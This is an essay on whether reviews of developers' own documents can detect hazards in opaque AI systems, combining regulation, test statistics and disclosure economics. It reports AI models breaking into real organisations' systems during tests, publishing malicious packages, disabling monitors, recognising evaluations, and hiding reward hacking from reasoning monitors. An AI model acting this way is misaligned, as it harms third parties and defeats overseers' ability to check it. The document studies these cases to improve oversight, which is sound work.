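# Can reviews based on developers' own documents detect hazards in opaque AI systems?

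## How a review of developer documents is supposed to work

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish reports on what a new model can do and how they tested it, send documents to regulators, and give customers notes on safe use. Any account of an AI system written by the company that built it counts as developer documentation. Regulators, business customers, researchers and journalists read this documentation to judge whether a system is safe enough to sell, buy or rely on. In a documentation-based review, the reviewer judges safety mainly by reading developer documentation rather than by testing the system.

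The reviewer looks for hazards, which are properties of a system that can cause harm under some conditions of use, whether or not they have done so yet. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses in one language has a hazard even if nobody has asked it about medicine in that language.

Much outside scrutiny of AI relies on published documents because anyone can read them, whereas testing a system well takes access, money and skill. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of the leading developers draw on public information and publicly available products. They consider such assessments valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

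### The main documents

The developer writes all of the documents below, sometimes with contributions from outside testers. They differ in their content, their readers and the decision those readers have to make.

| Document | Content | Main readers | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Short description of one trained model: purpose, performance, limits | Programmers and data scientists choosing a model | Whether to use the model, and for what |
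| System card | Capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards, published with a model | Business customers, researchers, journalists, officials | Whether to adopt the system, and with what extra safeguards |
| Risk report | Argument, with evidence, about how large a given risk from the developer's models is | The developer's own leadership, outside experts, regulators | Whether to release the model or go on using it |
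| Safety case | Structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whoever must approve that use | Whether to approve it |
| Technical file | Design, data, testing, human oversight and risk management | Public authorities and the outside assessors they designate | Whether the system meets the legal conditions for sale |

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, traces model cards to a 2018 proposal. It compares a model to an engine without a car, because a model does little on its own. A working product adds an interface, filters, connections to other data and some form of monitoring, and a hazard can come from any of these or from how they combine. Meta used that argument to justify system cards, and has published 22 of them, mostly on the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram.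 OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their most advanced models, with sections on safety tests and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Microsoft puts similar material into Transparency Notes, and Google into model cards and separate safety documents. These documents have no common format, so a customer who wants to compare two suppliers has to work out which information corresponds.

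Sidhpurwala and colleagues also explain how a customer should use a system card. A bank, for example, would first check the intended uses to see whether its own purpose is out of scope. It would then look for accuracy figures on the topics it cares about and use them to estimate how often the system will fail and how much each failure could cost. Last, it would use the known limitations, perhaps the most useful part, to decide where to add a filter or have an employee check the output before it is used. Every step depends on the developer having included the relevant facts in the card.

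Risk reports and safety cases are arguments more than descriptions. A system card can give a test result without a conclusion, but in a risk report the developer has to say what the result implies about the size of the risk. A safety case also sets out the main claim, the claims that support it and the evidence for those. If a developer argues that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon because it failed a set of chemistry tests, a critic can challenge that inference by asking whether the tests would have detected the ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says developers should be open about their safety cases for much the same reason, so that outsiders can see how a company justified its decisions.

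### What the law requires developers to write

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes its heaviest documentation requirements on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The current text of *Article 11*, published by the European Commission, requires the developer to draw up a technical file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The file is meant to show that the system complies with the Act and to give national authorities and notified bodies (outside assessors that member states designate) what they need to judge compliance for themselves. Small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified form. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the file must include the system's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable unintended outcomes,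 the measures for human oversight and how the developer identifies and reduces risks. The developer must keep the file for ten years.

None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in member states' setting up of the bodies that would do the assessing. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

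The large models behind chatbots and coding assistants fall under separate rules for "general-purpose AI", whose duties already apply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet them. Signatories write a framework that describes how they assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks that the most capable models may pose. Before putting a model on the market, they must identify those risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and repeat the process. They then send a model report on this work to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The AI Office also receives the unredacted framework. The code is optional, and it states that following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The Commission's enforcement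 powers started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The main US example is *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card or model card with the same information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of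 the risks from using their models internally. Developers can use the same documents in Europe and the United States, and the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the testing organisation METR, is a template that draws on both the European code and the Californian law.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover the chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) adds that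 the law does not specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, and that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote.

### Why a file cannot describe an AI system as it can a bridge

Reviewing on paper works well for things like bridges and bank ledgers, because the file can in principle describe everything the review needs to cover. The file on a bridge contains its dimensions, its materials and the loads it should carry. The mechanics that connect these are well understood, so a second engineer can redo the calculation at a desk and find a beam that is too thin. A bank ledger is even easier to review this way, because a balance is just the sum of the entries. Someone may have falsified an entry, so an auditor will want to compare some of them with outside records, but once the entries are right, the ledger has no further behaviour to check.

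Even if a developer handed over a modern AI model's full training data, its code and the billions of numbers that make up the finished model, no reader could work out from them what the model would do with an unfamiliar task. The usual way to find out is to run the model, but nobody can run it on every possible input. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the capabilities of these systems depend on context, the wording of the request, the tools they can use and the other software around them. Much of this does not exist until after the developer has finished the file.

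An AI system is opaque, in the sense used here, if nobody, including its developer, can reliably predict its behaviour in new situations from its design or internal workings. Brundage and colleagues use the word in a more everyday sense when they call AI development opaque, meaning that companies keep the details from outsiders. More disclosure would fix that secrecy, but it does little for opacity in the first sense, because developers cannot disclose an understanding they do not have. Bommasani and colleagues, in a report that otherwise argues for transparency, concede that what outsiders can gain from disclosure is limited by what developers know, and that developers alone do not fully understand the technology or its risks.

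Opacity comes in degrees, and developers learn a great deal by testing. But the file on an opaque system mostly records what people saw under the conditions they happened to try, rather than explaining how the system works.

### Five conditions for catching a hazard

For a review of documents to stop a hazard, five things have to happen in order. The developer must know of the hazard. Someone must write it down in a document that the reviewer receives. The reviewer must read that passage and recognise that it describes something dangerous. Finally, somebody with the power to change or stop the system must act.

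A finding about OpenAI's o1 model shows how the sequence can run. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that, in tests where o1 had reason to think it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to deactivate a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues grouped this with similar results from other companies and described the pattern as concerning in a report that went to California's governor in June 2025. SB 53, enacted that September and based in part on the report, requires large developers to address the risk that a model used inside the company might circumvent oversight. The step from finding to remedy is the weakest, because SB 53 is a general law that passed many months later and did not repair o1, and nobody can say how much this one result contributed to it.

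The chance of success at all five steps is a product:

P(caught) = P(known) × P(written | known) × P(read | written) × P(recognised | read) × P(acted on | recognised)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(read | written) is the probability that the reviewer reads the passage, given that the developer wrote it. Each factor counts only the hazards that passed the previous step, so the formula is exact and does not assume that the steps are independent. It omits cases where a reviewer notices a danger in the published test results that the developer overlooked. The simplest remedy is to count a hazard as known whenever the developer has the evidence for it, even if no one there has recognized the hazard.

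Now take some invented numbers, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Suppose the developer knows of 70% of the hazards in its system and writes down 80% of those. Reviewers read 60% of the passages concerned, recognise the danger in half of what they read, and get someone to act in 60% of the cases they recognise. Then

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The review catches one hazard in ten, although no single step looks disastrous. Even if every step worked 90% of the time, the review would catch only 59% of hazards.

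| Step | Invented value | P(caught) if this value rises by 0.1 | P(caught) if this value rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.7 | 0.115 | 0.144 |
| Written | 0.8 | 0.113 | 0.126 |
| Read | 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.168 |
| Recognised | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.202 |
| Acted on | 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.168 |

A gain of a given size helps most at the weakest step, which in this example is recognition, because each extra point at one step is multiplied by the product of the other four, and that product is largest for the weakest step. Perfect recognition would double the share of hazards caught. Getting developers to write down everything they know, the aim of most disclosure rules, would raise that share by only a quarter, because in this example they already write down most of it. If real developers withhold enough of what they know, improving disclosure would help more than improving recognition.

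The improvements in the table probably differ in difficulty and have side effects, which the table leaves out. Suppose a new rule makes developers write more, so that the share of known hazards they write down rises from 0.8 to 0.95, but the documents become so long that the share that reviewers read falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The catch then drops from 0.10 to 0.09. This is disclosure overload, in which readers miss important information or stop reading because there is so much other information.

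P(known) also differs from the other factors because it limits the share of hazards that any document review can detect. If it is 0.7, a review will miss at least three hazards in ten, however candid the document and however skilled the reader. The limit may be close to 1 for a bridge, but nobody knows what it is for an opaque system, because estimating it would require counting the hazards that no one has found.

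### Detecting hazards and holding developers to their word

A document can be worth demanding even if no reader finds a hazard in it, because it records what the developer claimed and when. A prosecutor, court or customer can later compare the claim with the facts. The five-step formula does not measure this use, which depends on whether the claim was specific enough to turn out false, whether contrary evidence reaches an outsider, and whether that outsider can penalize the developer.

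Supporters of California's law rely mainly on this kind of review. The law's "trust but verify" approach comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. He made the request in the same month that he vetoed a stricter bill. They think the state should trust developers to design their own safety practices, since developers know the technology best, but require them to publish enough for others to check those practices.

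Bommasani and colleagues draw their best evidence from history. American tobacco companies had internal research that confirmed the harm of smoking, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The tobacco companies' internal papers came to light decades later, largely through litigation that ended in a 1998 settlement estimated to cost the companies $200 billion or more over the following 25 years. A duty to publish internal findings, with penalties for false statements, would have made the companies choose much earlier between admitting what they knew and telling a lie that a single leaked memo could expose. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also argue that disclosure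 can help careful firms commercially. Once companies disclose their safety measures and others verify them, a firm that cuts corners stands out, and a careful firm has evidence to show in court if a user sues.

California's SB 53 contains many of the provisions this kind of review needs. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years in case of a dispute. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues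 that regulating AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Given this uncertainty, it favors laws that generate evidence, which let lawmakers act now and correct course later.

This is a good reason to require documents, even if reviewers turn out to be poor at spotting hazards. Penalties may also improve detection indirectly, since a company that expects someone to check its claims has a reason to test more carefully before making them. But there is little verification so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Because a company writes its own framework, it can also limit its exposure by promising little.

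Opacity also weakens the argument because a developer may not know that its model is hazardous. The tobacco and oil companies knew about the hazards of their products, and the public's problem was getting the evidence out of their files. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption is fair, and hard to avoid in a law that punishes false statements, but it means that a developer that tested a model competently, found nothing and said so has broken no rule if a hazard appears a year later.

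## Hazards the developer has not found

A developer can write an honest document and still leave out a serious hazard, because developers can only report what they have found. They learn about an opaque system mostly by running it, and what they find depends on the inputs they try, how they judge the results and how much of its real use they watch.

### How developers learn about a model

In an ordinary test, the developer chooses a set of inputs, runs the model on each and grades the results. An input may be a single chemistry question or a task that takes the model many hours. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers hide secret text (the flag) on another machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. Developers run many kinds of tests before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers how the models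 respond to requests that violate the company's usage policy and how safely they write code or operate a computer. It also covers reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut the developer did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long sections on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Red-teamers change their approach when an attack does not work, so they can find rare failures much faster than random testing. A single success proves that a hazard exists, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The result depends on the testers' skill, time and imagination, and a real attacker may have more of each. Anthropic has partly automated the work with a tool in which one AI model builds a scenario around another and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic cautioned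 that this tool probably produces higher failure rates than a fixed set of conditions would. The company also does not know how often those conditions arise in real use.

Once people are using the model, the developer can monitor how it behaves under real conditions, but this may reveal a hazard only after it has caused harm. There are far too many conversations for employees to read, so software, often another AI model, selects the ones that look suspicious. The software may miss a wrong medicine dose because it may look no more suspicious in a log than a correct one.

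### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose a developer draws n tests at random from the situations its model will meet in use, and the model passes all of them. If the model fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

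(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, so the results are still compatible with a rate that high. If people then use the model 100 million times, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures.

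| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but a developer cannot establish that from the tests alone. To bring the bound down to one failure in 100 million uses, a developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, which is impractical for long tasks. Anthropic used 150 runs to measure how often its models took severely harmful actions in one simulated hacking exercise, and even 150 runs without a failure would leave a bound of 2%.

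These figures are also the best case, because they assume that the tests are independent, that the grader detects every failure and that the tests resemble real use. Developers often write tests that are variations of one another. If 1,000 questions come from 50 templates, and the model handles every version of a template the same way, the developer has in effect run 50 tests and the bound is about 6%. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

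A mismatch between tests and real use can be a bigger problem. Suppose that 1% of real requests are unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because they are in a language nobody tested. All of those requests could fail, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or 1.3 million failures in 100 million uses. More tests of the same kind could not bring the bound below 1%. Deliberate misuse is worse still, because an attacker keeps trying until a request works rather than sending requests at random.

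### Which harms developers name

Whether the tests resemble real use depends partly on which harms the developer has thought of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about which harms developers consider. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, limitations or similar subjects. About 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the website's template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, with much copying between cards. After removing duplicates and merging similar entries, Rao and colleagues had 2,863 distinct risks.

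The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories, and checked samples by hand. They then did the same sorting for 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI. The comparison uses all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates.

| Type of harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
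|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Model failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers focused on problems they could see while building and testing a model, such as biased outputs or poor results on long texts. These are real concerns, and the first two categories account for about half of recorded incidents. The largest gap is in malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The developer of one video model had listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". This is relevant, but a reader would not learn from it what to guard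 against.

Researchers also gave some risks too little attention. Rao and colleagues compared the cards with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. Malicious use made up 17% of the list, much closer to its share of incidents, but misinformation made up only 6%. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18%, against 4% of incidents, though Rao and colleagues point out that such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news as single events. They suggest that both groups underrate misuse because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict, especially for developers.

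The comparison is limited evidence of what developers know. A developer may leave fraud out of a model card because it never considered fraud or because it thought the risk too obvious to mention. Which incidents enter the database depends on news coverage. Most of the cards also come from a very different setting than large companies' system cards, which discuss misuse at length. The study does support the claim that people who build a model tend to describe the model's faults, while many of the harms come from what other people do with it.

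### When the model recognises the test

A test that closely copies real use can still mislead if the model detects a difference. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves. The model can pick up clues in the text it receives, such as an implausible company name or a message that reads as if another AI wrote it.

The 3/n bound shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those, but fails with probability p whenever it does not suspect a test, which includes all real use. Each test now exposes a failure with probability (1 − a)p, and the bound becomes

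p ≈ 3/[(1 − a)n]

If the model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests as tests, only the other 100 provide information about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, a clean result provides no information about real use.

Developers know that a model may recognize tests or deliberately underperform on them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on both possibilities in its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) asked whether deception by the model could significantly distort the company's own evidence, and whether the model could reason about evaluations well enough to do so. Such sections are useful to a reader, but they depend on further tests of the same model. A developer who counts the times a model writes that it suspects a test will miss any times it detects one without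 writing so.

Tests can also overstate a hazard, because a model may behave worse when it concludes that nothing is real. Anthropic found this in the 150-run hacking exercise, where Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of them it treated the whole environment as a simulation, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but described the people as bots or actors. The exercise was in fact a simulation, so the model was right, and Anthropic could not tell how far the 82% applied to real situations. Readers cannot tell whether such a figure is too high or too low.

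### The tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic built that exercise because the same conclusion had already been wrong in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes capture-the-flag tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the environment, supplied by an outside company named Irregular, had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the connection. Before late July, anyone at Anthropic describing these tests would sincerely have described a sealed simulation.

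The three models ended up outside in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and it obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from the scanner to go further into that company's systems.
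- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the incidents only because it went looking. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its past test runs. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The review itself was incomplete, because the automated search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no further case as serious. (These incidents are separate from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that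 case, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.)

Reviewers would not have found the open connection by reading a written account of the tests, because the account would have been consistent. Someone had to check the network or read the logs. Evidence of the January incident was in the logs for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Under the generous rule that a developer "knows" whatever it has evidence for, Anthropic knew of the hazard all that time, but no employee could have written it down.

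The company's first explanation was also wrong, so anyone who relied on its July document would have been misled about the cause, even though the account was honest. In that document, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models kept describing the real systems as part of the exercise in their reasoning. By September, it had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, varying the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward the conclusion that let it continue. The company conceded that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

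Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had described milder forms in earlier system cards, but it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. A faint sign did appear during development, when Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which included some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which look for behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and the difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs. Discounting such a small difference was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a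 mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

### A measure that improved while the problem grew

Developers increasingly learn about a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Relying on that reasoning would have worked badly in the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems over the record, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

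Training can make written reasoning even less informative. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

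If the 26% increase means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, using accurate figures, while the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving more of them unmentioned.

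Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. The amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the result shows how a penalty can have this effect but is not a finding about Gemini 4 Argon. A falling count of bad behaviour in a developer's document means little without a second measure that does not depend on the model's own account. Google had such a measure because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning.

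### What the developer's advantage is worth

One can reply that developers know more about their models than anyone else. The two cases support this, since Anthropic discovered break-ins that the victims had missed, and only Google could have compared those training runs. Outsiders learned of both because the companies published their findings. A regulator that ignored developer documentation because it is incomplete would usually know less.

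A developer may know far more than anyone else about the hazards in its model and still know of only half of them. So readers can take a hazard listed in the developer's document seriously, since a company has little reason to invent one, but they should be more careful about what they infer when the document lists none.

How much to infer depends on how good the search was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 30% suspicion that a model has a certain hazard, and that the developer would report the hazard if it found it. If the developer's tests would catch it 70% of the time, a document that does not mention it should lower the suspicion to 11%:

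(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11

If the tests would catch a hazard only 20% of the time, a clean result should lower the suspicion that it exists only to 26%. The document reporting that result could have the same wording as one reporting a clean result from more sensitive tests.

A useful document therefore has to describe the search as well as the result: how many tests the developer ran, how it chose and graded them, how far they differ from real use, and how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. It helps even more if the developer has tried its tests on a model with a known fault. When Anthropic simulated the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a ninth, which Anthropic had trained to reward hack, attacked in 38% of runs. The ninth model's result makes the other eight more convincing, because it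 shows that the test can detect at least one model that would attack. The test might still miss a model with a different fault.

Despite the developer's advantage, outsiders may still have something to add, since their blind spots may differ. Anthropic started its review only after another company's disclosure. It has since given METR, which has criticised Anthropic's alignment tests, wide access to investigate the incidents. Independent testing can find hazards the developer missed, but a reviewer with only the developer's documents is mostly limited to the questions the developer thought to ask.

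## Hazards the developer knows about but does not report

A developer that finds a hazard in its model must decide whether to mention it in a document that outsiders will read, and how plainly. Strategic disclosure means making those choices to serve one's own interests. A company can do this without lying, by leaving out an unfavourable test or reporting it in a form that few readers will work through. Economists have studied such choices since the late 1970s. One early, optimistic result was that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by keeping quiet, because outsiders infer the bad news from its silence.

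### Why silence should give bad news away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose a safety test places every AI model at one of four levels, from 1 (the worst) to 4 (the best), with a quarter of models at each level. Each developer knows its model's level and can publish it or say nothing, but cannot lie. Customers pay more for a model the higher they believe its level to be. If no developer publishes, customers can only assume that each model is at the average level, 2.5.

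A developer with a level-4 model loses from that assumption, so it publishes. Customers then know that any silent developer has a model at level 1, 2 or 3, and they lower their estimate for silent developers' models to 2. A developer at level 3 now publishes too, though it would have gained by publishing even before this. The estimate then falls to 1.5, so a developer at level 2 also does better by publishing. Only developers at level 1 stay silent, so customers can infer their level from their silence.

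Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary, because readers would learn as much from a missing cyberattack test result as from a bad one.

The argument depends on four demanding conditions, all of which are doubtful for AI. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) lists three: readers can verify what a company discloses, disclosure costs almost nothing, and readers treat silence with extreme scepticism. The fourth is that readers know the company has the information.

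### When readers do not know what the developer knows

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), examined what happens when investors are unsure whether a manager has any news to report. The four levels show the effect. Take 200 developers, of which half have run the safety test. The 100 that have not run it have nothing to publish, and their models average 2.5. The other 100 have 25 models at each level. If those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, the correct estimate for a silent developer is

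(100 × 2.5 + 25 × 1 + 25 × 2) / 150 ≈ 2.17

The unravelling stops at level 2, because customers already think slightly better of that developer's model than it deserves, and the developer would lose by publishing. Two-thirds of the silent developers have nothing to report, and customers can't tell them apart from the third who are withholding something.

The result depends on how common the test is:

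| Share of developers that ran the test | Levels that stay silent | Correct estimate for a silent developer | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.17 | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 95% | 1 | 1.26 | 83% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

A reader can learn a good deal when a developer leaves out a test that nearly every large company runs, but much less when the test is unusual. Many of the most informative AI tests are unusual, such as the hacking exercise Anthropic built after its models' break-ins.

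### When disclosure is costly or hard to check

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that a cost of publishing can also stop the process. Suppose publishing costs a developer as much as it would gain from being thought 0.6 of a level better. Developers at levels 4 and 3 still publish, but one at level 2 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 1.4 after the cost and customers already assume 1.5 for a silent developer. If the cost is 1.2 levels, only developers at level 4 publish. Those with mediocre results then stay silent along with those with bad ones, and a reader cannot tell them apart.

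*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) points out that AI developers need dedicated staff for safety tests, records of training data and version management to produce full documentation. If a company keeps its models closed, documenting them may also reveal something useful to competitors about its training methods, data or design.

The condition that readers can verify a disclosure matters even more, because without it a developer at level 1 can claim to be at level 4. Penalties for false statements discourage this only if somebody can show that the statement was false. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked whether about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models came with the basic settings another tester would need to repeat them, such as the question template and the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the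 results. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

Readers usually cannot compare sources, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark (a standard set of test questions) had a result from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the groups. Different settings can cause such differences without any dishonesty. The data cover benchmark scores in general, not only safety tests, but a reader who cannot reproduce a mathematics score is unlikely to be able to reproduce one for dangerous behaviour.

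### How people react to silence

Even where the other conditions hold, readers may not draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. In each pair of volunteers, a sender saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses, much as a company gains when customers think well of its product.

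Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones because they expected receivers to guess too high after silence. On average, their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers, but behaviour moved towards what the theory predicts when the experimenters revealed the true number after every round.

The need for feedback is the most important finding for AI. A customer who reads a system card with no section on some hazard may learn what the developer left out only years later, after an accident, or never. In the meantime, the customer has little chance to develop the suspicion that the argument requires.

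### Bad news in complicated form

A law can make disclosure compulsory, but the developer usually still decides how to present the facts. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports a second experiment, in which senders had to tell the truth and could choose only how complicated to make it. The secret number was between 1 and 10. The sender picked a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer produced that many whole numbers, some of them negative, which added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could show the receiver a plain "3" or a table of 20 numbers that summed to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

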